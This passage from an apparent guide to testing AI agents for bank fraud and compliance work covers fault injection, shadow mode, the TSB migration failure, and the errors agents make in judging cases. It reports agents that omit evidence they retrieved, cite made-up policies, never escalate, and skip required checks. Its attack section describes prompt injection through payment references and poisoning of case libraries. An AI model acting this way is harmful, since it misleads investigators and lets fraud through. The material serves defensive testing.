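Testers also need to vary how long a fault lasts. Gupta separates faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds intermittent faults and bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) A bank could base its own mix on its incident log.

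The most worrying results concern faults that don't stop the agent. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the worst 77. When agents failed, they usually accepted the wrong information and used it confidently; they seldom crashed. The scenarios didn't involve fraud work, but a fraud-screening agent that receives a week-old account history could easily do the same.

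A fault test should check the agent's finding as well as the error log. If testers remove the suspicious transfers from a customer's history and the agent closes the alert, the run has failed even though every tool returned a success code. Testers should run some of these tests during a replay at peak speed, when retries do the most harm. Switching off the main model at peak also shows whether the fallback can handle the full load.

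Fault injection tests only the failures that someone thought to include. It can't find a configuration mistake in the live system unless the test system has the same mistake.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent investigates a copy of each live alert, but the existing process still decides every case, so the agent's findings don't affect payments. The bank stores these findings and compares them with the investigators' decisions and, later, with the fraud reports.

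This is the first test that uses current fraud and live data, including any database delays. It can run at full volume for weeks, so it may include a month-end surge or a sanctions-list update that nobody would have thought to record. The investigators shouldn't see the agent's findings before they decide, or the comparison will partly measure how persuasive the agent is.

Resolving disagreements may take more work than the bank expects. If the agent and the investigators disagree on 5% of 2,000 cases, someone has to re-examine those 100 cases, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the agent. The bank can't assume that every disagreement is the agent's mistake, because the investigators could be wrong.

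Shadow mode still carries risk because the agent needs access to live data. Its account should be read-only, and the bank should cap how much database capacity it can use, because the extra lookups could slow down the screening of real payments.

Shadow mode can't test actions, because the agent's findings don't trigger any. The firm doesn't learn whether the card system handles a duplicate block correctly or how customers respond to the agent's questions. Labels still arrive late, and the firm still doesn't know how a payment blocked by the existing process would have turned out.

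### A small live share

Eventually the agent has to decide some real cases. The bank picks a small random share of customers and lets the agent handle their alerts, but only for payments below a set amount. Picking customers is better than picking single payments, because otherwise the agent might handle one of a thief's three transfers while the old process handles the other two.

The limit on payment amount also limits the possible loss. Suppose the example bank gives the agent 1% of its daily alerts, all for payments under £100. Those 1,089 alerts would include about 90 frauds. At the expected error rate, the agent would wrongly close two or three of them a day, and the bank would lose less than £300. If the agent closed all 90, the bank would lose less than £9,000 a day.

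Giving the agent a share of live alerts tests what happens after a decision. Cards get blocked, customers complain, and investigators receive the agent's escalations along with their other work. But success with small payments is weak evidence about large ones, since stealing a house deposit takes different methods from testing a stolen card on a £5 purchase. Thieves also have little reason to study an agent that handles 1% of alerts, but may start once it handles all of them. The trial's length should depend on how many frauds it needs to include.

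A live test on 1% of traffic does not test the system at full volume. The bank can also run the agent in shadow mode on the other 99%, so that it processes all the traffic but its decisions take effect only on the 1%.

### TSB's missing test

In April 2018, the British bank TSB had a system failure after skipping a realistic load test. It was moving about 5.2 million customers from a computer platform run by Lloyds Banking Group to one built by SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. The failure did not involve AI or fraud screening, but a bank with a new agent would be just as tempted to make the same testing decisions.

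The new platform had two data centres that were meant to run at the same time and share the customers. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the bank's two regulators, TSB had planned to test both together under load. But TSB had no separate copy of the platform to test on, and the platform was already running some live services. A full test would have taken cash machines offline for three or four hours. SABIS proposed testing only one data centre, and TSB agreed.

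Engineers had set up the two data centres differently, so it was wrong to assume that two could easily manage a load that one could carry. Testing a single data centre could not have revealed the problem, however heavy the load. After the switch, customers would log in through one data centre and have their next request sent to the other, which had no record of the login. Many got a message that their session had expired.

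TSB's staff made the decision informally, kept no record of it and did not report it to senior committees, because they saw it as a technical matter. The 65-page test report mentioned that the tests had used one data centre, but only as a reason to expect better performance in live use. Executives relied on a two-page summary that left out the associated risk. They received it at 5:19 pm the day before the board met to approve the move.

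The FCA concluded that the missing test would probably have found the fault, which other tests had not detected. TSB (2019) cited nine successful "dress rehearsals and transition events" (transition events were early launches of parts of the platform) and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The pilot was useful for finding everyday problems, but 1,600 people are equivalent to about 0.03% of TSB's 5.2 million customers.

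TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to review the failure. The review found that TSB had lowered its load target for internet banking after the system missed the original target in tests, according to Tech Monitor. Slaughter and May also counted 4,424 defects still open when the platform went live. TSB disputed that analysis and said that only 98 defects in its own count were relevant to the migration. The PRA reports that when the board met four days before the launch, fraud operations were among eight essential areas still awaiting a fix or a workaround.

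TSB couldn't go back to its old platform after the move. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The regulators later fined it a total of £48.65 million, and the PRA fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

A more gradual launch would have limited the harm. TSB called in IBM after the failure. According to Computer Weekly, IBM described another bank's migration that launched first to project members, then expanded to staff and later to selected groups of customers. An agent is easier to introduce gradually than a whole banking platform, because the old process can keep running beside it.

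### The FCA's AI Live Testing

British firms can get help with live trials from the FCA's AI Live Testing programme. The FCA and its technical partner, the testing company Advai, first learn about the firm's system, then examine the firm's plans for testing and controlling it, and finally help test it. The FCA looks at both the model and how the whole firm uses the AI, including the controls on inputs and outputs.

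The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) summarises 67 responses to the proposal, covering the benefits that respondents expected and the difficulties of putting AI into use. Some said that a model can behave very differently in actual use than in earlier tests. A few noted that firms often evaluate a model alone and then connect it to others, so the tests need to cover the connections too. The document includes no measurements to support these views.

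The first group of firms, which was due to start in October 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) named eight more for a second group, including Barclays, Experian, GoCardless and UBS. They began testing in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. Their projects include money-laundering detection, customer identity checks and payments made by AI agents, but the FCA's announcement doesn't list payment-fraud screening.

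In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from the programme. It plans to publish a full evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

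## What mistakes do agents make in judging cases?

An agent can receive every record it requests, complete and on time, and still reach the wrong verdict. Load tests and fault injection won't reveal these errors, so testers have to compare the agent's verdicts with the correct ones, and also with those of a cheaper system, such as the classifier that raised the alert.

### Sixty hard cases

Sharma made both comparisons on 60 simulated mobile-money transactions from PaySim, after removing the balance shortcut. A classifier was unsure about all 60, giving each a score between 0.2 and 0.8, and half were fraudulent. The agent ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B and started with only a case number. It had to reach a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate within eight rounds, using at least two of its four evidence tools. One of these tools measured the distance to similar past cases.

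The agent got 39 cases right (65.0%). Simply calling every score of 0.5 or more a fraud got 43 right (71.7%).

The agent disagreed with the classifier on eight cases. It was right in two and wrong in six. In all eight, the classifier leaned towards fraud, and the agent answered "not fraud", citing a smaller distance to a known legitimate case than to a known fraud. The agent's instructions were to treat the classifier's score as the strongest single signal.

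One of the eight was a fraudulent cash-out of 411,566.70, at the 94th percentile for cash-outs. The receiving account had an opening balance of zero and had taken money from nine senders. The classifier's score was 0.677, and the two inputs that most affected it both pointed to fraud. In its rationale, the agent described the score as the strongest evidence and mentioned that nine senders could be suspicious. It still concluded "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate case was closer, at a distance of 0.014, than the nearest fraud, at 0.072.

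Those distances are less informative than they seem. Legitimate transactions in PaySim outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 700 to one. Unless the two reference groups are similar in size, the legitimate group will usually contain the closer match, even when the payment is fraudulent. Thieves also try to make their payments look ordinary.

The agent never chose to escalate a case, so Sharma wrote a rule that sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule would have escalated two cases, including the cash-out, and the agent was wrong on both. But Sharma devised it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new cases. The agent was also still less accurate than the classifier on the other 58 cases, getting 39 right compared with the classifier's 41.

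The experiment was small, and a six-to-two split is weak evidence that agents make decisions worse. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time. Sharma ran one prompt once, on a model much weaker than those a bank would choose now. The percentages are also useless for forecasting results in a live queue, because the sample was balanced and fraud is rare. Only 184 of the 103,165 test transactions that received middling scores from Sharma's basic classifier were fraudulent.

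A newer model might not fix the main problem, though. As Sharma notes, all of the agent's tools drew on the same classifier and the same data, so it had little independent evidence to help it do better. The card-fraud agent built by Shuster and colleagues did improve on its classifier. It could write its own database queries and map where the cardholder had shopped, which may explain much of the difference.

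A bank can repeat Sharma's comparison cheaply on its own labelled cases. It should separately count the classifier's mistakes that the agent corrects and the new mistakes that the agent introduces, because overall accuracy can change little even when there are many of both.

### Retrieved evidence in money-laundering triage

Access to more evidence made a large difference in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, which tested ways of sorting money-laundering alerts into dismiss, monitor and escalate. The main dataset contains over 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated by a statistical model fitted to confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. A second source, the simulator AMLSim, lets testers add or remove laundering patterns. The systems learned from the earliest 70% of alerts and were tested on the latest 20%, which is closer to real use than Sharma's random split.

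| Method | PR-AUC | Precision of escalations | Recall of escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.41 | 18% | 78% |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 31% | 60% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.63 | 42% | 66% |
| Model of links between accounts | 0.69 | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 49% | 73% |
| Retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 53% | 75% |

PR-AUC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Testers draw the curve by ranking the alerts from most to least suspicious, moving a cut-off down the list, and plotting precision against recall at each point. They often calculate the area as average precision, the measure Sharma used, which is the mean of the precision at each truly suspicious alert. Suppose two of ten alerts are suspicious. A system that ranks them first and fourth has a precision of 1/1 and 2/4 at those alerts, so it scores 0.75.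 If it ranks them second and fourth, it scores 0.5.

On its own, the language model received only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. Retrieval added the customer's profile, policy documents, descriptions of laundering patterns and similar past cases, and accounted for 0.19 of the 0.23 improvement in PR-AUC. The rest came with counterfactual checks, in which the system alters or removes a key fact and tests whether the verdict and rationale change to match.

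Even so, a conventional model of the links between accounts came within 0.02 of the version with retrieval, and would presumably cost far less to run. The paper doesn't name its language models, and its alerts were synthetic. The component that judged the altered cases could be a small model trained on labelled alerts. If so, some of the final 0.04 may come from conventional machine learning.

### Evidence that the agent never finds or leaves out

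Tests of late-2026 models on real financial crime are rare. *AMLBench* tested GPT-6 Astra on 24 cryptocurrency thefts from 2018 to 2025. The agent started from a few known transfers and had to list every transfer used to launder the money. Its precision averaged 80.8% and its recall 59.7%.

Some results were much worse than the averages. In the three largest cases, each with more than 48,000 relevant transfers, the agent's recall was below 2%. In the largest, the theft from the exchange Upbit, the agent stopped after 34 of its 50 permitted rounds, having seen 0.62% of the relevant transfers. Its precision was 85%, so a reviewer who checked only what the agent had submitted would have found it mostly correct and might have thought the investigation was thorough.

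In other cases the agent found the evidence and then left it out. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only six transfers. Only one of the six was relevant, and it was the clue the agent had started with. Some omissions are defensible, as in another case where the agent left out 193 relevant transfers, 192 of which had an amount of zero. In the Bitpoint case, the agent made the opposite mistake of submitting too much. It found 49 of the 52 relevant transfers but submitted 648 in total, a precision of under 8%.

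Models that find similar amounts of evidence can differ greatly in how much they report. On the theft from the exchange Bybit, GPT-6 Astra reported 52% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while three GPT-5.6 models reported less than 5%. All four had precision above 87%.

Most card-fraud alerts are much smaller than these cases, but a network of money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money) could be large enough to cause similar trouble. Testers should include some very large cases and report recall by case size. They should also log which relevant records the agent retrieved and which it used in its finding, because better searches or more rounds can help if the agent never retrieved a record, but not if it retrieved the record and left it out.

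### Invented evidence

A rationale can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* measured several versions of this mistake:

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to real evidence | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains the facts stated | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
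| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the model alone had few documents to cite. It is also odd that 38% of its citations pointed to nothing, because the paper describes an automatic verifier that rejected such citations from every version. Even the best version left 12% of sentences without proper support. If its 3% rate of numerical errors applied to each finding, the example bank would receive about 3,300 findings a day with a wrong amount, date or threshold.

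Software can detect many of these errors before anyone reads the finding. It can look up every cited record, recalculate every total and compare every quoted policy with the current text.

It is harder to tell whether the cited evidence actually produced the verdict. One test is to remove the most important item from a copy of the case, as if it had never existed, and run the agent again. The rationale should stop relying on that item, and the verdict should move in the expected direction. The version with retrieval and checks passed this test 76% of the time, compared with 57% for retrieval without the checks and 39% for the model alone. Gabani cites related research in which models' explanations of their answers differed sharply from other measures of what had influenced those answers.

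### Different verdicts on the same case

Sharma ran the agent once per case, so a second run might not have produced the same 39 correct answers. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) repeated compliance cases to measure how often agents change their decisions. An agent using Claude Sonnet gave the same decision every time on 41 of 50 cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 22. An agent using GPT-OSS repeated its decision on 43 cases and its tool sequence on 46. In three cases, it repeated its tool sequence every time but still changed its decision. An agent using Qwen repeated both on all 50.

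If 18% of the example bank's alerts could go either way, as with the Sonnet agent, that would be about 19,600 alerts a day.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, a common way to make it pick words less randomly, doesn't always prevent variation in its output. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran five models 480 times on financial tasks. At zero temperature, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the same output every time, while a 120-billion-parameter model was only 12.5% consistent, even with fixed random seeds. However, outputs with different wording can still give the same verdict, and a small model can give the same wrong answer every time.

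Stronger models are inconsistent too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the errors involved images, so the figures don't carry over directly to payment records. Agents' results may vary more than single answers, because an early difference changes what an agent looks up next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated general agent tasks five times, and agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

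An agent's score can vary widely between runs even when it finds the right evidence. On one *AMLBench* case, two runs of GPT-6 Astra listed the same 30 correct transfers, but one run added 18 wrong ones. Its F1 score was 70.6%, compared with 89.6% for the other run.

The software around a model can also change the explanation it produces. In an August 2026 article for the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, the audit consultant Majid Mumtaz described a comparison of four set-ups that all used a DeepSeek model, the same 284,000 payment records and the same method for finding unusual ones. A basic Python script produced a shallow summary. The output from a set-up built with the software framework LangGraph suggested organised criminals outside the company, based on devices, internet addresses and times of day. Another set-up used CrewAI, which lets the user give each agent a backstory, such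 as long experience as a forensic accountant. Its output attributed the problem to managers overriding controls. The output from a set-up built with AutoGen concentrated on technical fixes.

Mumtaz treats these mostly as differences of style and recommends CrewAI for boardroom presentations. A bank should be more worried, because outside criminals and dishonest managers call for different responses, and the article has no accuracy figures to show which explanation the payments supported. If a backstory can make an agent suspect staff instead of outsiders, any change to the prompt needs the same testing as a change of model.

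To measure consistency, testers can run a few hundred labelled cases five or ten times each and report how often all runs of a case give the same verdict. They should also include close variants, such as a case with its transactions reordered or the customer's name changed. In live use, the bank could run borderline cases twice and escalate them if the verdicts differ, which would roughly double the model cost for those cases.

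### Mistakes that several agents share

Running an agent twice on the same case catches only the mistakes that change between runs. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that included exams for investment analysts. The models were consistent on 60% of the 2,014 wrong answers. In 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to three rewordings of the question, so a majority vote among the three would have confirmed the mistake.

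Sharma's results show the same problem between an agent and a classifier. The classifier was wrong on 17 of the 60 cases, and the agent agreed with it on 15 of those 17. A rule that escalates disagreements would miss all 15.

Suppose the example bank has a second agent check every alert that the first one closes. The first wrongly closes 270 frauds a day. If the second made independent mistakes at the same 3% rate, it would miss about eight of the 270. If it repeated 60% of the first agent's mistakes, it would miss at least 162. If both agents used the same model, tools and case library, the number missed seems likely to be closer to 162 than to eight.

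Using models from different companies should reduce the mistakes they share, but probably won't eliminate them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that eight models from different families all failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for fraud cases.

A bank can measure how much two agents' errors overlap by testing both on a set of labelled frauds and counting how many of the first agent's errors the second repeats. If the second misses 3% of all frauds but 60% of the ones the first missed, it is a poor check on the first. Different evidence, such as a phone call to the customer or data that neither the classifier nor the first agent used, may help more than a different model.

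### Drift

An agent that passes every test in March may do badly in September because fraud has changed. This is one form of drift. Legitimate payments change too, and a new instalment service or a popular concert can produce thousands that look strange by last year's standards. The agent's library of past cases and its policy documents also go out of date.

Little research shows how fast any of this happens. Of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation that Gabani examined, only one focused on drift. Its detector flagged conversations unlike earlier ones and passed them to a second language model, which judged whether the change was harmless or a sign of an attack.

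An overall error rate can hide an agent's early failures on a new scam. Suppose a new scam accounts for 90 of the example bank's 9,000 true alerts a day, and the agent wrongly closes half of those 90. The overall share of frauds wrongly closed rises only from 3% to about 3.5%. The bank therefore needs to break down error rates by type of fraud and type of payment, as well as by month.

Before launch, the bank can freeze the agent and its case library at an old date and replay each later month in turn. How fast the error grows gives a rough idea of how often the bank will need to update the agent. In live use, the bank can test the agent every week on a fixed set of old cases and a set of newly confirmed frauds and legitimate payments. If results on the new cases get worse while those on the fixed set hold steady, the payments have probably changed. If results on the fixed set also change,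 the agent has changed, perhaps because the supplier altered the model, which can happen without notice. Gabani describes a 2025 study, *AI Watchman*, that detected unannounced changes in what models refused to discuss.

Confirmations of fraud arrive weeks late, so the bank also needs faster, rougher signals, such as the share of alerts the agent closes, the number of steps per case, and the share of cases with no close match in the library. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to have people reread a sample of cases, though it doesn't prove that the agent has become less accurate.

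### Deliberate attacks

Criminals can also try to cause mistakes. Payment records contain text that outsiders write, such as the reference on a transfer, a merchant's trading name or an email from the customer under investigation. A language model reads this text alongside its instructions, so a criminal can include wording meant to influence the verdict. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

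Gabani cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding. Some attacks that worked on one company's model also worked on another's. A criminal can try repeatedly, which raises the chance of success. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts at a 0.5% success rate would have a 39% chance of at least one success, and ten at 8.5% would have a 59% chance.

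*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested banking agents that serve customers directly and can change contact details, reset PINs and move money. A simulated fraudster tried 107 attacks on each of four agents, which used Google's smaller models and open-weight ones. The agents resisted 49.5% to 64.5% of the attacks. They did fairly well against hostile text in records or messages, resisting it in six to eight of nine tasks. They did worst on money-mule cases, resisting only one or two of nine. They also had difficulty with attacks that unfolded over several steps, resisting four to nine of 17. In these attacks, a request might look acceptable by itself but be unsafe because of something the caller had revealed earlier.

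Those tests gave the agents the relevant policy documents. When the best agent had to find the right policy among 698 documents, its success rate fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The results are preliminary because each attack ran only once, a language model graded the conversations, and there were no honest customers, so the tests did not penalize agents for refusing too many legitimate requests. Criminals also have fewer chances to argue with an agent that investigates alerts than with one that talks to them.

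A bank can test for hostile text by running two copies of each labelled case, one with ordinary text in the fields that outsiders control and one with text written to sway the agent. Because verdicts can vary between runs of the same case, testers should run the ordinary copies several times and count only changes beyond that normal variation as successful attacks. The bank should also limit what a successful attack can do. Hostile text can't directly make an agent release a payment if the agent has no power to do so, but it can still mislead the person who reads the agent's finding.

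Poisoning the reference data is a slower attack. An agent that compares new payments with past cases depends on the labels of those cases, so someone who adds false examples to the library can make a kind of fraud look normal. Gabani recommends testing the integrity of retrieved evidence as well as the quality of answers. Testers can mislabel a few cases in a copy of the library and count how many verdicts change. Sharma's agent, which relied heavily on its nearest past cases, would probably have done badly on this test.

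This can happen without criminal involvement. If the example bank files every closed alert as legitimate, 270 frauds a day enter the library with the wrong label, and the agent will use them to justify closing similar alerts. New cases should stay out of the library until customers have had time to report a fraud, and somebody other than the agent should confirm the labels of cases that strongly influence its decisions.

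Criminals may also probe the system's thresholds by watching which payments go through. Signs include groups of related accounts making payments just under a limit, or a series of small payments followed by a large one. The random checks that firms already make on low-scoring payments help because criminals can't learn to avoid them. Testers can slightly change the amounts and timing of known frauds and measure how quickly recall falls. If a tiny change lets most of the frauds pass, the system depends too much on one threshold.

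Flooding means setting off large numbers of harmless alerts to hide a few real thefts. If criminals caused 20,000 extra false alerts in a day, the example bank's agent would pass about 2,000 of them to people, adding 11% to their queue, even if it worked perfectly under the extra load. The bank can rehearse this by adding a burst of similar, harmless alerts to a replay that contains known frauds. It should then check how many of those frauds the agent still finds and how much longer it takes to get a decision on them.

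## How is the work divided into steps, and which steps should a person decide?

A modular workflow lets an agent handle one small part of a case at a time, with a check on its work before the next part begins, so mistakes and attacks do less harm.

### A workflow as a graph

Engineers usually draw a modular workflow as a directed graph. Each node is a step, and each arrow shows where a step's output goes next. If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is acyclic, and a case can't go round in circles. For the £4,000 transfer to a new payee, the steps might be:

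| Step | Receives | Returns | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect records | Payment number | Histories of both accounts | Read-only account lookup |
| 2. Check the payee | Payee's history | Similar fraud cases, with case numbers | Search of past cases |
| 3. Check the customer's habits | Customer's history | Unusual features, with record numbers | None |
| 4. Draft a finding | Results of steps 2 and 3 | Recommendation and reasons | None |
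| 5. Decide | Finding and original records | Release or reject | A person decides |

Steps 2 and 3 can run at the same time because neither needs the other's result. A person makes the decision at step 5, and ordinary software carries it out.

Ordinary software should also enforce the order of the steps. A language model whose prompt says "always check the payee first" will usually do so, but not always. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that every extra rule in a prompt competes with the others for the model's attention. On a travel-planning benchmark, *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) reports 11 broken constraints for a system with its workflow fixed in code, compared with 275 for one without. Only about 36% of the fixed-workflow system's plans passed every test, so a fixed order doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

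Each step should have only the permissions it needs. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend building limits into the tools, so that they reject any forbidden request from the model. For example, a tool that puts payments on hold could accept only the number of the payment under investigation. This also limits the harm that hostile text in a payment reference can cause.

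Between steps, a program checks that the output has every required field and cites real records. Output that fails goes back for a retry or on to a person. Each step also writes a log of its input, output, tool calls and model version. If the bank later learns that it released a fraudulent transfer, it can find the first step that went wrong and rerun that step alone.

Some faults are hard to see in a drawing of the graph. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 reports from users of 13 software frameworks and classed 783 as faults in workflow logic. In about three-quarters of these, the layout of the graph looked fine. For example, two steps running in parallel might save their results under the same name, and one would overwrite the other. If steps 2 and 3 both saved a field called "risk", the bank could lose the warning about the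 payee without any error message. Other faults included a request for human approval that appeared before there was anything to approve, and a coordinating agent with tools it should not have had.

Dividing the work more finely isn't always better. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gave the same five-part tax decision to one, two, three or five agents. One agent got 72% of cases right, two or three got 83%, and five got 77%. With five agents, 39 of the 46 wrong results first went wrong at the last step, where one agent combined the other four agents' records. The study used only 40 invented cases, too few to show which division is best, but it suggests a bank should compare a few divisions before choosing one.

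### How errors build up

Suppose a workflow has five steps, each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is:

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904$$

At the example bank, about 10,500 of the 108,900 daily alerts would contain at least one wrong step, even though the individual steps are very accurate. Not all of those alerts would end in a wrong verdict.

In practice, errors at different steps are rarely independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the exact rule, which is to multiply each step's accuracy on the cases where every earlier step was right. Suppose all the errors fall on a difficult tenth of cases, where each step is right only 80% of the time. Each step still averages 98%, and about 93% of all cases are now right throughout, which looks like an improvement. But only 33% of the difficult cases are right throughout.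 Since thieves try to make their payments difficult to judge, the bank should probably worry more about accuracy on the difficult cases than about the overall figure.

Whatever the pattern, if each of five steps is right on 98% of cases, all five will be right on between 90% and 98% of cases. This range holds only if the bank measures each step's accuracy inside the running workflow, because a step that scores 98% on correct inputs will do worse once it receives other steps' mistakes.

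Checks between steps reduce the build-up. Santos gives a formula for a step with accuracy $p$ when a check catches and repairs a share $q$ of its mistakes:

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,q$$

If the check corrects 80% of the mistakes, each step's accuracy rises from 98% to 99.6%, and all five steps are right about 98% of the time. If it corrects only 40%, perhaps because it tends to make the same mistakes as the step it checks, all five are right about 94% of the time. Both results assume that the check never makes a correct answer wrong.

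Format checks fix almost none of the mistakes that matter most. In a second experiment, Santos replaced one step's record with a wrong one that had the right format and a plausible citation. Accuracy fell by 32 to 49 percentage points across the four set-ups, while forced timeouts and a failed lookup did little harm. The workflow later replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and later steps had sometimes already used the false one. When a check finds a bad record, the bank therefore has to rerun every step that relied on it.

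A better check covers the evidence as well as the conclusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent teams, mostly on research questions. The mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the mistake appeared before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the runs. Where human labels existed, the model located the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. For the £4,000 transfer, the results favour a check straight after step 2 or 3, with access to the original account histories.

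A second language model can do that checking, but it will miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from the second model's skill as a reviewer rather than from using two different models, because two reviews by the second model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared as many errors with the model it was checking as a checker from the same family did.

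### Stripe's compliance reviews

Stripe has a person check every step in its system, which handles compliance reviews of customers, not payment fraud. ZenML's *AI Agent-Powered Compliance Review Automation for Financial Services* (2024), a summary of a talk by Stripe and Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls these reviews enhanced due diligence, the closer checks firms make on higher-risk customers. Phillippi and Cui of Stripe described the system on the AWS Machine Learning Blog in June 2026.

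Stripe splits each review into sub-questions and arranges them in an acyclic graph. An agent researches and answers each question. A human reviewer reads the agent's answer as background, then has to answer the question personally. Only the reviewer's answer carries over to later questions, so an agent's mistake can spread only if the reviewer accepts it.

Phillippi and Cui explain that one agent working through the whole review would have put too much effort into the wrong things. Small questions are also easier to test. Stripe compares the agent's work on a question with human standards before any reviewer sees it, and adds questions gradually. It began with questions that an agent could research before a reviewer opened the case. It keeps a full log of every run.

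Median handling time fell by 26%, and reviewers gave the agents a helpfulness rating of over 96%. The saving is fairly modest given that analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time finding documents across different systems. But Stripe had started with the questions that were easiest to automate and expects larger savings from the rest. The rating matters because, according to a speaker in the talk that ZenML summarises, reviewers who find an agent helpful only 80% of the time learn to distrust it and redo the research themselves.

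Stripe hasn't published how often the agents' answers were wrong, how often reviewers changed them, or how many mistakes remained in the final decisions, so readers can't tell whether the reviews got better. Helpfulness is a poor substitute for these figures, because a reviewer can find a well-written wrong answer helpful if nobody discovers the mistake.

### Amazon's sanctions screening

Amazon lets agents decide most cases in its sanctions screening, which it described on the same blog in November 2025. The system screens about 2 billion transactions a day for more than 160 Amazon businesses.

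A matching program first compares names and other details with the sanctions lists and deliberately flags too many possible matches. Conventional machine-learning models then discard the weak matches, and agents investigate the rest. One agent compares names, including transliterations and nicknames. Another compares addresses, a third determines whether the party is a person or an organisation, and a fourth examines identity documents and business registrations. When all four have finished, a fifth agent weighs their results and classifies the match as true or false. If an agent's confidence falls below a set threshold, the case goes to a human investigator.

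In early versions, the order wasn't fixed, and agents skipped the address check when two names looked different enough to make it seem unnecessary, as an experienced investigator might. Agents could then miss a sanctioned person who used an alias, or whose name they misjudged after it was converted from Arabic into English. The address check could be the one most likely to expose the mistake, but the agent would skip it because of that mistake. The case file would also lack a step that Amazon's written procedure required.

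Amazon responded by fixing the order of the steps in code, which guarantees that every investigation follows the procedure and leaves a complete record. For example, the step that checks whether a name belongs to a person or an organisation always comes before name matching. The agents still have freedom within their own steps, because no fixed set of rules could cover every way of writing a Chinese or Arabic name in English.

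Amazon reports that the agents automate decisions for over 60% of its volume, and that they achieved 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall on historical decisions. In 1,000 test cases, 96% accuracy means 40 wrong verdicts. With 100% recall, all 40 must be false alarms, and 96% precision then means the other 960 were correctly confirmed matches, leaving no cases that the agents correctly cleared. Even allowing for rounding, at least two-thirds of the test cases must have been true matches, although most sanctions alerts are false alarms. Amazon either used an unusual set of cases or defined its measures in an unusual way, and it doesn't explain which.

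If the "historical decisions" used as labels are those of Amazon's own investigators, an agent that cleared a match an investigator had wrongly cleared would be scored as correct. That would also make it hard to see how Amazon established its claim that the agents outperform humans. Amazon doesn't report how many true matches the test contained, how the agents have performed since launch, or separate error rates for the cases that no person sees. It also describes human involvement as rare, which is odd if up to 40% of the volume still needs a person.

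| | Stripe | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Reviews of higher-risk customers | Sanctions matches |
| Who decides | A person, on every sub-question | Agents, for over 60% of volume |
| When a person is involved | Always | When confidence is low |
| Reported result | 26% lower median handling time | 96% precision and 100% recall on past decisions |
| Main gap | No error rates | No error rates for automatic decisions in live use |

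Both accounts come from the companies themselves, on a blog that promotes the cloud services they used, and neither company reports an outside evaluation. The companies measured different things, so readers can't use the figures to judge which design is safer.

The designs fail in different ways. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops every case at the same step, from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop. Stripe's checkpoints work even if an agent is confidently wrong, provided the reviewer notices the error, while Amazon's escalation works only if the agent's confidence falls when it is wrong. Escalation can fail badly, as it did with Sharma's agent, which never chose to escalate any of its 60 hard cases.

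### Where to put a human checkpoint

People who see too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex, so asking a person to approve everything isn't the safest choice. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do, though a bank would need to break damage down into more specific categories.

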